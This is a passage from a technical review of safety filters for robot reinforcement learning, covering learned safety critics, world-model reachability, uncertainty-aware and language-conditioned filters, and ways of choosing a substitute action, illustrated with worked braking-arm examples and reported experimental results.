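where $\delta$ limits how much one update may change the policy and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected change in risk at any state. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\delta$ = 0.01, for example, the term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. A limit on a probability is useless above 1, so in such a case the theorem helps only if $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the critic's overestimate, which the formula subtracts, is large enough to compensate.

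In five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing an upright block and a quadruped learning to walk, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task rewards. Lowering the permitted failure rate reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with a permitted rate of zero, quite a few failures occurred before the failure rate dropped after about 500 runs. They attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training. A critic that starts with no recorded failures can't learn to recognize them until the robot has caused some.

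Newer filters still use a safety critic and switch to a backup policy. Many now learn to predict the smallest future safety margin, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, rather than a discounted sum of violations. Some of these filters learn mostly inside a world model.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Whatever the critic learns, someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would lead to a violation, and a constructed critic produces these results:

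| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Adjustment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 1 | 196 | 21.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 catches six more dangers and causes 39 more false alarms, or 6.5 for each extra danger caught. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches three more and causes 147 more false alarms, or 49 for each. The second change is worthwhile only if a violation is worse than 49 unnecessary corrections. An arm hitting somebody's head is certainly that bad, but a toppled block probably isn't.

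Because dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions that even a fairly good critic flags are safe. At a threshold of 0.1, only 19 of the 215 flagged actions are dangerous. Real critics can flag actions much more readily than this one, as Recovery RL's did on Yang and colleagues' quadruped.

The threshold also determines how early the system reacts. Zhang and Guo calculate this for a run in which the risk rises steadily until a violation occurs. If it rises from 0.1 to 1 over 100 steps, a threshold of 0.5 stops the run after 44 steps and a threshold of 0.8 after 77. The higher threshold gives the robot more experience per run, but leaves only 23 steps to prevent the violation.

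### Reachability inside a world model

A *world model* lets a robot predict the results of actions without carrying them out. Its first part, the encoder, compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers called the *latent state* $z$. Its second part predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Both parts learn from recordings of a robot at work. The latent state is much smaller than an image, so the model can predict it quickly.

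Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used such a model to build *latent safety filters*. A person labels recorded images as safe or failed, for example because sweets have spilled out of a bag. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give a positive value for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. It replaces the distance to an obstacle that reachability normally uses as its margin. The filter then needs a value function that satisfies

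$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where the world model supplies the next latent state $z'$. If $V(z)$ is negative, the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. This can happen before any sweets are visible outside the bag, because the robot has already pulled up the bottom too fast.

The latent state in one experiment had 544 numbers, too many to compute $V$ on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a network to approximate $V$ by trial and error entirely inside the world model. In a first navigation test, they started each imagined run from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps, because the model's predictions become less accurate as a run goes on. The training also produces a backup policy, so nobody has to demonstrate how to rescue a bag that is about to spill.

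The first test used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, a problem small enough that the results could be compared with an exact solution. The second used a simulated arm that was allowed to push and tilt objects in a cluttered scene but not topple them. In the third, a real arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Across the study, Nakamura and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.984 for detecting unsafe states and 63.6% fewer safety violations than a policy trained only by imitation. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe states that the filter detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the filter would miss 1.6% of unsafe states. The filter also corrected the actions of people controlling the real arm remotely, and it worked with bags of other colours.

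This extends reachability to failures that no one could write as an equation. But even a perfect solution would guarantee safety only within the world model, and only against what the classifier labels as failure. The 2026 review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* therefore treats such filters as useful safeguards without strict guarantees. It also notes that the filters' abrupt corrections can disrupt a task, and that newer versions aim for smoother ones.

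A filter also can't use information that the encoder discards. If the latent state doesn't record whether a cup is full, the filter makes the same decision for a full cup and an empty one. It either restricts the robot unnecessarily when the cup is empty or allows motions that spill the full one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this causes and compares three ways to use safety labels. Engineers can train a classifier on top of a finished world model, include the labels in the world model's training, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone.

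### When the world model is wrong

World models can be most misleading in the most dangerous situations, because recordings contain few examples of serious failures. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) demonstrate this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, using a simulated car and two forbidden regions, one of which the car never enters in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe spot elsewhere. A safety filter that relies on this prediction would allow the action.

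The obvious check would be whether the predicted latent state looks unfamiliar. It fails here, because the world model turned an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking prediction. Seo and colleagues measure uncertainty about the step itself. They train $K$ networks, each with a different random start, to predict the next latent state as a probability distribution $\hat f_k$. The uncertainty is

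$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k \hat f_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k H(\hat f_k),$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks have learned how random it is. If each network confidently predicts something different, the average is much wider than any single prediction and $u$ is large. That indicates a lack of relevant data.

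Seo and colleagues then count an uncertain step as a failure. With an uncertainty limit $\epsilon$ and a positive scaling factor $\kappa$, the new margin is

$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}.$$

They compute reachability with this margin, so the backup policy learns to steer the robot away from unfamiliar situations before it enters them. An ordinary detector of unfamiliar inputs would only raise an alarm. The idea resembles the distance rule of García and Fernández and has the same drawback of rejecting new but harmless actions.

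Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out data to choose a threshold with a known error rate. The score for each held-out run is a high quantile of the uncertainties that occurred during it. With 99 such runs and the threshold at the 95th-lowest score, a new run of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. Scoring whole runs matters because successive steps in a run are not independent.

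This calibration limits only false alarms, and only in situations like those in the recordings. It can't limit the number of missed dangers, because there is no sample of situations the robot has never met. Seo and colleagues report that the filter steered away from hazards in simulation and with a real arm. One of the arm's tasks was the block-pulling game Jenga, for which the training data showed only a few of the ways a tower can fall.

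A threshold fixed in advance also can't adjust if the world model gets worse during use. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares each prediction with the latent state the encoder infers from the next observation. The filter uses recent errors to build a set of latent states that could be the true one, then uses the lowest value of $V$ in that set. Larger errors make the set larger and the filter more cautious. The filter can react only after an error occurs, so it helps more with a gradual decline than with a single unexpected error.

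### Caution that follows the policy's confidence

A filter can also adjust to how similar the robot's surroundings are to those in the task policy's training. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this in simulation with a small racing car. The task policy was trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners. A separate network learned to compress and reconstruct the laser scans from that training. When it reconstructs a new scan badly, the scan is probably unlike those in training, so the system lowers its confidence in the policy.

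The filter is a control barrier function rather than a learned critic, and it uses the equations of the car's motion and three braking manoeuvres. Confidence sets the share of the safety margin that the car may lose in one step, from 8% at no confidence to 55% at full confidence. Borquez and Fisac ran 60 laps per method on tracks with sharper corners, first with the road friction that the filter assumed and then with much less.

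| Method | Crashes, assumed friction | Lap time | Crashes, low friction | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Always cautious (8%) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (55%) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adaptive filter was as safe as the cautious one and 2% to 4% faster. The gain is small, and Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary. The laser can't measure friction, so the method worked on the slippery road only because the unfamiliar corners were also the places where low friction mattered most. On a familiar but icy corner, confidence would stay high, so the filter would stay permissive.

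### Safety rules in words

A latent safety filter learns one definition of failure, so a new rule normally requires training a new filter. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single critic that also receives the rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The sentence is combined with two camera views and the arm's position by the image and text processing part of π0.5, a large pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) policy for robots. The critic's estimate for the same scene can therefore change with the rule.

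They tested it on simulated arms in 50 scenes per task, alongside a set of filters, each trained for one rule. The controller doing the task did not account for the rules. In the stacking tasks, the rule specified which block to grasp next, and the controller always reached first for a different one.

| Task and measure | No filter | One filter per rule | One filter for all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
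| Placing a block: collisions | 76% | 56% | 46% |
| Placing a block: success | 100% | 54% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 58% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: right order | 0% | 74% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: finished | 0% | 34% | 52% |

The language-conditioned filter performed reasonably well compared with the specialised ones, except in wiping. But neither kind was safe in the two collision tasks, and in wiping both stopped nearly all useful work. Blurry perception can't be the only cause of the collisions, because the language-conditioned filter still collided in 46% of the placing runs when the critic received exact object positions from the simulator.

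The wording did affect what the arm touched. In scenes with one forbidden and one permitted object, it touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. With objects that were not in the critic's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the gap shrank from 48 percentage points to 8. New colours were easier to recognise. When Tabbara and colleagues replaced two of the colours in a three-block stacking task with unfamiliar ones, the filter kept the right order in 82% of runs.

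The learned critic could in principle cover rules that have no geometric form, which the forbidden regions of Brunke and colleagues cannot. But Tabbara and colleagues used distances to define failure in all three tasks, so they have not yet shown this advantage.

### Where do examples of danger come from?

All the critics need examples of failure, which someone has to produce. When the failures are spilled sweets or toppled blocks, this takes only a little cleaning up. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that people can supervise the recording and that data from other tasks is good enough, since the examples only have to show how things go wrong. Their result with 1,000 recorded steps suggests that a small set can be enough in a simple scene. Training inside a world model further reduces the number of real failures needed, because the backup policy can learn from failures simulated by the model.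 The world model itself still needs recordings that cover the consequences of bad actions.

None of this is acceptable when people could be injured. In those cases, the remaining options are a simulator or a rule that treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous.

Labelling the data takes additional work, which pretrained models that process images and text might take over. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that didn't, where a failure meant that the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labelled 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the harmless images. RoboBrain2.0-32B correctly labelled 85.6% of the failures, but also labelled 64.4% of the harmless images as failures. Two others labelled every image harmless and were still 50% accurate, because half the images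 were harmless.

A critic trained on Gemini's labels would learn to treat nearly half of these failures as safe. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the models could help label training data but are not reliable enough to define failure for a working filter. In their own experiments, they took their definition of failure from the simulator.

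## What can the robot do instead?

After a check flags an action, the robot still has to do something, and it often has only about a tenth of a second to decide what. Choosing "no action" means sending a zero, which stops the robot if its actions set its speed but keeps it moving at the same speed if they set its acceleration.

The braking example is simple enough to work out every safe answer. The arm is 0.14 m from the obstacle and moving towards it at 0.7 m/s, and the task policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the arm instead applies an acceleration $a$ for 0.1 s and then brakes as hard as it can, it stops short of the obstacle by

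$$m(a) = (0.07 - 0.005\,a) - \frac{(0.7 + 0.1\,a)^2}{4}.$$

The first term is the distance left after the step, and the second is the distance the arm then needs to stop. Within the arm's limits of ±2 m/s², the margin $m$ is at least zero only for accelerations from −2 to about −1.44 m/s², so the arm has to brake hard but can choose how hard within that range.

### The smallest change that passes

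Projection finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

$$\min_{a}\ \tfrac12\big\|a - a^{\text{task}}\big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(s)^{\top}a \le b_i(s)\ \text{ for every limit } i.$$

When every limit is linear in the action, as here, this is a *quadratic program*. Standard software solves such problems quickly, and they have exactly one best answer if any action satisfies all the limits. OptLayer and many filters based on control barrier functions solve problems of this kind.

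For the arm, projection gives an acceleration of −1.44 m/s². After the step, the arm is moving at 0.56 m/s and needs the entire 7.7 cm between it and the obstacle to stop, so full braking is the only safe action from then on. If the brakes were 2.5% weaker than modeled, the arm would hit the obstacle. If it had braked fully from the start, it would have avoided the obstacle even with brakes up to 12.5% weaker.

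When the proposed action lies outside the safe set, projection replaces it with the closest safe action, which is on the edge of the set. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a robot exploring with projection tries actions on the edge far more often than actions inside. An engineer can compensate by moving the edge inwards. For example, the CBF condition in the braking example, with a rate of 5 per second, required at least 1.75 m/s² of braking and left about 1 cm to spare.

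### A safety layer with learned limits

The engineers who built OptLayer wrote its limits by hand. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned them from data instead. They start from *safety signals*, measured quantities $\bar c_i(s)$ that must stay below limits $C_i$, such as a temperature or the closeness to a wall. A small neural network predicts each signal one step ahead:

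$$\bar c_i(s') \approx \bar c_i(s) + g(s;w_i)^{\top}a.$$

The network, with weights $w_i$, takes the state as input and outputs $g$, which describes how strongly each component of the action raises the signal. Although $g$ can depend on the state in a complicated way, the predicted signal is always linear in the action, so finding the closest allowed action remains a quadratic program.

Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 runs of random actions per task and trained the network to minimise the squared prediction error. A single hidden layer of ten neurons was enough. When they kept one random action throughout each run, the predictions were more accurate but the safety layer worked less well than when they chose a new random action at every step. They attribute this to the wider exploration in the data where the action changed at every step.

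If at most one limit is active at a time, the quadratic program has a solution that takes three lines of code. Writing $g_i$ for the network's output for limit $i$, the safety layer calculates

$$\lambda_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g_i^{\top}a^{\text{task}} + \bar c_i(s) - C_i}{g_i^{\top}g_i}\right\}$$

for every limit and executes $a = a^{\text{task}} - \lambda_j\, g_j$, where $j$ is the limit with the largest $\lambda$. The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If no action would exceed its limit, all the $\lambda$ are zero and the proposal goes through unchanged.

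Suppose a ball is at 0.88 m and must not go beyond 0.90 m. The task policy outputs a velocity of 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.4 m/s along it, for 0.1 s. Then $g$ is (0.1, 0), the predicted position is 0.93 m, and $\lambda$ is 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. The corrected velocity is 0.2 m/s towards the wall and still 0.4 m/s along it, so the ball ends at the 0.90 m limit.

The assumption that only one limit is active fails in a corner. If the ball is also 0.02 m from a limit in the other direction, moving at 0.4 m/s would take it 0.02 m past that limit, which gives a $\lambda$ of 2. The formula corrects only for the limit with the larger $\lambda$, so the ball crosses the other one. A general solver would slow the ball to 0.2 m/s in both directions. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their tests, and suggest replacing the two wall distances with a single signal, the smaller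 of the two.

The researchers tested two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks in simulation, with ten training runs per task. With the safety layer, the ball and the spaceship never left the permitted area. When the researchers used penalties in the reward instead, there were many violations at every setting they tried.

These results depended partly on moving the limits away from the walls, by 0.1 units for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, whose corridor is 1 unit wide. The ball's action sets its velocity, so a zero action leaves its position unchanged, as the formula predicts. The spaceship's action sets its thrust, so it keeps drifting when the action is zero. The formula has no term for this drift, so the extra distance from the walls has to allow for it.

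A fast robot can need much more room. In the braking example, a limit 5 cm from the obstacle would allow the full acceleration even with a perfect one-step prediction, because the arm would still be 6 cm away after that step. Dalal and colleagues chose physical systems in which correcting one or a few actions is enough, and they say the goal may not be achievable in general.

### When the limits leave no action

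Two limits can conflict. Suppose an object approaches the braking arm from behind, and the arm must brake no harder than 1 m/s² to stay ahead of it, but the obstacle in front requires at least 1.44 m/s². No acceleration satisfies both limits, so a quadratic program returns no action. Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes that a solution exists. Kiemel objects more broadly that safety layers usually lack recursive feasibility, the guarantee that a safe action now leaves a safe action available at the next step.

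Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this for mobile robots on a flat surface. They measure danger with a *safety index*, which for obstacle $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d_i^{\,n} - k\,\dot d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the smallest permitted distance and $\dot d_i$ the rate at which the distance changes. The engineer chooses the positive numbers $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$. The index rises as the robot gets closer or approaches faster, and a positive value means danger. An action passes if the largest index at the next step is at most zero or has fallen by a set amount $\eta$.

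The new part is a rule for choosing the numbers so that some action always passes. If the robot can decelerate at up to $a_{\text{brake}}$ and its speed relative to an obstacle never exceeds $v_{\max}$, the rule for very short time steps is

$$\frac{n\,\big(\sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} + k\,v_{\max}\big)^{\frac{n-1}{n}}}{k} \;\le\; \frac{a_{\text{brake}}}{v_{\max}}.$$

With $n=1$, this reduces to $k \ge v_{\max}/a_{\text{brake}}$. For an arm that never exceeds 0.7 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², $k$ must be at least 0.35 s. The index then stays at or below zero at full speed only if the arm keeps at least 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 m away, plus $\sigma$. The 0.245 m is twice the arm's real stopping distance and the same distance that the repaired hand-written rule required. By this measure, the arm in the example is already too close, although it can still stop. The version for longer time steps also uses $n=1$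 but needs a larger $k$.

Zhao and colleagues find the substitute by querying a simulator or a learned model that returns the next state for any action, so they don't need equations of motion. From the rejected action, the algorithm moves in several random directions, doubling its step until it reaches an action that passes. It then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the edge of the safe set, and executes the closest edge point it found.

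For the arm, steps of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² lead from +2 to −1.75, which is safe. Eight halvings then locate the edge of the safe range to within 0.01 m/s², so the search in the right direction takes 12 queries. With a first step of 1 m/s², the search would go from +2 to +1, then −1, then −5, jumping over the whole safe range and leaving the arm's limits. In such cases the algorithm tests a grid of actions and makes the grid finer until an action passes. This always works eventually if the safe set has some width, but it can take many tests. With ten values per component, the grid has 100 actions for a robot with two controls and 10 million for an arm with seven joints.

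In Safety Gym's simulated navigation tasks, the robot never violated a safety rule and earned 95% ± 9% of the reward that leading safe learning methods achieved. The proof assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at a time, so it doesn't cover a conflict like the one between the obstacle in front and the object behind. Kiemel also notes that the index is task-specific, so an arm among several obstacles would need a new index and a new proof.

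### When the closest action is to stand still

Projection can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. When a robot heads straight for a wall, the closest safe velocity is zero. If the task policy proposes the same movement again at the next step, the robot stays where it is.

Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, changed the way of measuring closeness to avoid this. Their robots act on camera images, and a world model predicts the risk of each planned movement. For a plan of $T$ steps with actions $u_k$, they measure the distance from the proposed plan as

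$$d = \frac1T\sum_{k}\Big[\big\|u_k-u_k^{\text{task}}\big\|^2 + \big(\|u_k\|-\|u_k^{\text{task}}\|\big)^2\Big].$$

The first part is the usual squared distance, and the second penalizes a change in speed. Suppose the robot heads straight for a wall at speed $v$. Under the usual measure, the penalty is $v^2$ for stopping and $v^2+w^2$ for sliding along the wall at speed $w$, so stopping always has the lower penalty. Under the new measure, the penalty is $2v^2$ for stopping and only $1.5v^2$ for sliding at half speed.

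If the world model predicts that the proposed plan is too risky, the system samples 128 alternatives, concentrates on the best eight, and repeats this for three rounds. It then executes the plan closest to the proposal among all those that pass the risk check. Changing only the distance measure used for this last choice reduced unnecessary stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per run in simulated mazes the robot hadn't seen before, and raised the share of runs that reached the goal safely from 72.1% to 75.8%. Violations also rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.1% of runs. The change made practically no difference in a two-room task or with a simulated arm.

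In the mazes, 77.3% of runs reached the goal safely with the complete method, compared with 50.0% with no filter. On the full set of tests for an object-pushing task, the method made almost no difference (75.7% and 75.6%). Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a search near the original plan may not find a way out of a deep dead end.

### Handing over to a backup policy

A backup policy carries out its designed behavior regardless of the proposed action. For the braking arm, the obvious backup is full braking, which leaves a margin of 1.75 cm. Any acceleration from −2 to about −1.20 m/s² is then available at the next step, whereas after projection only one is available. Full braking shortens the arm's travel in that 0.1 s by less than 3 mm compared with projection.

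The result is different if the proposal is only slightly unsafe. If the task policy had proposed −1.40 m/s², projection would have changed it by 0.04 and full braking by 0.60. A robot that works close to its limits all day would jerk at every full-braking correction.

Braking alone can't dodge a moving object or keep a walking robot upright. A hand-designed controller can do more. Yang and colleagues' recovery controller kept their quadruped on its feet, and Kiemel describes work in which predefined controllers served as backups for parking a car and hovering a helicopter. Such a controller only helps in situations its designer planned for. For gas turbines, Hans and colleagues considered either using an existing controller that was safe but inefficient or learning a backup policy from a teacher's data.

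A learned evasive policy can help a robot dodge a flying ball, but it must be trained separately and doesn't guarantee safety. If its training reward depends only on safety, engineers can reuse it for other tasks, as Kiemel and colleagues did. But reuse is limited because a new tool on the arm or a new kind of obstacle changes what the policy can achieve.

### Drawing another action

If the policy assigns probabilities to a range of actions, the system can keep sampling until an action passes the safety check, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did with their conservative critic. This reuses the existing check and needs no optimiser or separate policy.

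In the braking example, an acceleration drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 m/s² is safe only 14% of the time, so there is a 22% chance that ten draws all fail. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes 31 draws. Sampling from a real policy would often do worse, because the policy has just proposed full acceleration and probably rarely samples hard braking.

Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and colleagues that samples new actions near the rejected one. The replacement stays closer to what the task policy proposed, but the method works only if a safe action is close by. For the arm, the nearest safe action is 3.44 m/s² from the proposed one, so a search within 1 m/s² would never find it. Krasowski and colleagues also mention the opposite preference, choosing the action that keeps the robot as far as possible from unsafe states.

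Repeated draws also give the check more chances to make a mistake, as Kiemel points out. Suppose the check passes all safe actions but also 5% of the dangerous ones, and its errors are independent. With a single draw and braking as the fallback, the arm executes a dangerous action 4.3% of the time. With up to ten draws, this rises to about 20%, because most of the draws are dangerous and the system keeps drawing until one passes. A critic's errors aren't independent, since it tends to misjudge whole regions of similar actions, but a search that covers more actions is also more likely to find such a region.

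More draws are harmless if the check never passes a dangerous action, so resampling suits a verified dynamics model better than a learned critic.

The candidates can come from a conventional planner instead of being generated at random. In *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Racing* (2024), the planner generates a set of trajectories whenever the learned policy picks an infeasible one. The system discards the infeasible candidates and chooses the one closest to the policy's original choice, measured by the squared difference in position over the whole trajectory. Unlike projecting a single action, which considers only the next command, this comparison takes into account where the car ends up.

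In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) store every action that takes the robot from a dangerous state to a safe one. The system groups the stored cases by similarity and looks up the matching group when the robot is in danger again. If the proposed action is in that group, the robot executes it. Otherwise, it executes the stored action that earned the highest reward.

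Across six simulated tasks, adding this memory to one standard learning algorithm reduced failures during training by 44% to 94%. The system still had failure rates of about 10% when pushing a block and 45% in one navigation task. At the start of training, the memory contains few or no safer actions. An action that worked in a similar state may fail in the current one, and the system doesn't check it again before the robot executes it.

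### Training a network to edit actions

Projection solves an optimisation problem at every decision. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, trained a network to output the correction directly. Their method, SEditor, has a task policy that considers only the task and a second policy, the editor, that receives the state and the proposed action $\hat a$ and outputs a change $\Delta a$. The robot executes

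$$a = \text{clip}\big(\hat a + 2\,\Delta a\big),$$

where "clip" cuts the result off at the robot's limits. The factor of 2 lets the editor overrule any proposal. For the arm, $\Delta a$ has the same range as the acceleration, from −2 to 2, and turning +2 into −2 requires a change of −4. Most proposals need no correction, so the editor's output can stay near zero most of the time, which makes it easier to learn.

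The editor learns to maximise

$$-\max\big\{0,\;Q_{\text{task}}(s,\hat a)-Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\big\} + \lambda\,Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a).$$

$Q_{\text{task}}$ is the task reward that the robot can expect after an action, and $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is higher when it can expect fewer violations. The weight $\lambda$ rises automatically when violations exceed a target rate and falls when they are below it. The first term measures an edit by how much task reward it loses, rather than by how far the edited action is from the original. Suppose a robot can avoid a box equally well by turning left into an open corridor or right into a dead end. The two turns are equal under ordinary projection, but the corridor scores better under this measure. Yu and colleagues found that it worked better than the ordinary distance in some tasks.

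$Q_{\text{safe}}$ also covers violations many steps ahead, so the editor can learn to intervene before the robot reaches a state from which it can't recover. Dalal and colleagues' layer predicts only the next step.

Yu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 12 navigation tasks and two racing tasks, and report violation rates as low as one per 2,000 steps. On some tasks, the rate was up to 200 times lower than for a learning algorithm that had no safety constraints and earned similar task rewards. For a robot that takes ten actions per second, one violation per 2,000 steps is still one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The editor starts with no knowledge of what is dangerous, so it has to learn from violations. Yu and colleagues recommend the method for training in simulation or in a protected setting. An engineer could add a check after the editor, but would then need another way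 to choose a safe action when an edited one fails the check.

### Offering only safe actions

*Masking* rules out unsafe actions before the robot chooses, so none has to be replaced afterwards. When the robot chooses from a finite list, the system sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the arm could only choose between −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s², masking would leave −2 as the only option, however low a probability the policy had given it.

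This method must check every action before the policy chooses, while the others start by checking only the action the policy proposes. Checking every action is easy when the choice is among five accelerations, but not when the robot has seven joints with ten settings each. Krasowski and colleagues add that if only one or a few actions can be verified in the time available, the robot can't learn properly because it has no other actions to compare them with.

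For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the full range into the safe one. Applied to the arm, this would give

$$a = -2 + 0.14\,\big(a^{\text{task}} + 2\big).$$

A proposal of +2 becomes −1.44, 0 becomes −1.72, and −1.8, which was already safe, becomes −1.97. Projection would have left −1.8 unchanged. The same policy output therefore produces a different physical action whenever the safe range changes.

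Their version also requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. The arm's full range is centred on 0 and its safe range on −1.72, so their version doesn't apply in the situation where it is needed. They suggest using more flexible shapes instead, which would take more computation.

### Comparing the substitutes

The table shows how each method handles a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², assuming an exact check. The margin is how far short of the obstacle the arm would stop if it braked fully from the next step on.

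| Method | Acceleration | Margin | Work per decision | If no action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −1.44 m/s² | 0 cm | one optimisation problem | no solution |
| Full braking | −2.00 m/s² | 1.75 cm | none after the check | brakes anyway |
| Up to ten uniform draws | −1.72 m/s² on average, if one passes | 0.9 cm on average | up to ten checks | all draws fail |
| Squeezing the range | −1.44 m/s² | 0 cm | finding the whole safe range | no range to offer |
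| Learned editor | depends on its training | unknown | one pass through a network | outputs an action anyway |

Full braking is the best choice for this arm because it adds 1.75 cm of margin, reduces progress by less than 3 mm, and is the fastest to compute. Projection is more useful when proposed actions are often slightly unsafe or when the robot can steer around an obstacle. In those cases, its limits should include a margin.

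In more complicated settings, the choice of method can depend on computing time. Dalal and colleagues' formula takes almost no time, but Deng and colleagues' search took more than 196 milliseconds for one in twenty decisions in the mazes, on a fast graphics card. At 0.7 m/s, the arm would travel almost 14 cm in that time, the entire distance to the obstacle.

Several methods combine a search with a backup for this reason. The system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) first tries to adjust an unsafe plan and executes a failsafe manoeuvre if it doesn't find a safe one. The manoeuvre can come from the last safe plan, as in a predictive safety filter. Deng and colleagues use either a zero action or the candidate with the lowest predicted risk as a backup. When they blurred the camera images in the two-room task, the robot used these backups more often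 near the doorway. It reached the goal safely in 56.5% of runs, compared with 62.0% without any filter.

### When nothing is safe

Sometimes the robot has no safe action left. Suppose the arm has accelerated for one step, so it is 0.06 m from the obstacle and moving at 0.9 m/s. A collision is certain, but the arm can still affect how severe it is. The arm hits the obstacle at about 0.75 m/s with full braking, 0.9 m/s with zero acceleration, and about 1.02 m/s with full acceleration. Braking reduces the impact energy by 30% compared with zero acceleration. A filter that only distinguishes safe from unsafe actions treats all three as equally unsafe, so an engineer has to specify separately which violation is the least harmful.

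A robot can also stop and ask a person. Krasowski and colleagues mention human feedback as one possible source of a replacement action. But a person needs at least a second or so to understand the situation and respond, and the arm would travel 0.7 m in one second, so it has to stop before asking. A walking robot would first need to reach a stable stance, and a robot with balls flying at it can never safely wait.

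Asking a person is more useful when the danger isn't urgent, for example when the robot is holding a cup of water and can't tell whether the object below is a laptop or a tray. The person may know something that the sensors can't measure.

The robot can't ask a person about every flagged action. In one of Kiemel and colleagues' tests, the system made ten decisions per second and changed 7.5% of the actions, which would have meant one question about every 1.3 seconds. A more practical rule is to let an automatic substitute handle single corrections and call a person only if the robot has stopped and the task policy keeps outputting the same blocked movement.

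## Does a model that detects danger also choose a safer action?

Some methods, such as those of Bharadhwaj and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues, use one learned model both to flag an action and to choose its replacement. This works only if the model can tell apart several actions in the same situation. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested that ability separately for VLA policies and found that models good at detecting danger were barely better than chance at ranking the alternatives.

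### Sixteen candidates and an exact copy of the world

A VLA policy involves chance, so it can produce different movements from the same images and instruction. In Bolla's experiments, all in simulation, each run of the policy outputs a sequence of ten actions covering half a second. The robot carries out the first five, then runs the policy again. At each decision, Bolla draws 16 sequences. The first is the proposal, which the robot would execute without a filter.

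The filter tests the proposal in an exact copy of the simulator and lets it through if it breaks no safety rule. Otherwise, it simulates the other 15 candidates and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 break a rule, it also simulates two fallback motions. One lifts the gripper by about 2 cm, and the other also moves it about 1.2 cm away from the nearest object that isn't part of the task. The robot executes one of these if it causes fewer violations than any of the candidates.

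An episode counts as unsafe if the robot pushes an uninvolved object more than 5 mm, presses on something with more than 200 N, hits itself, or tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees (30 in one benchmark).

The copy is exact, so no other model could predict the outcomes of these candidates better. A different filter could still be safer, because this one predicts only half a second ahead and doesn't check whether the robot can stay safe afterwards.

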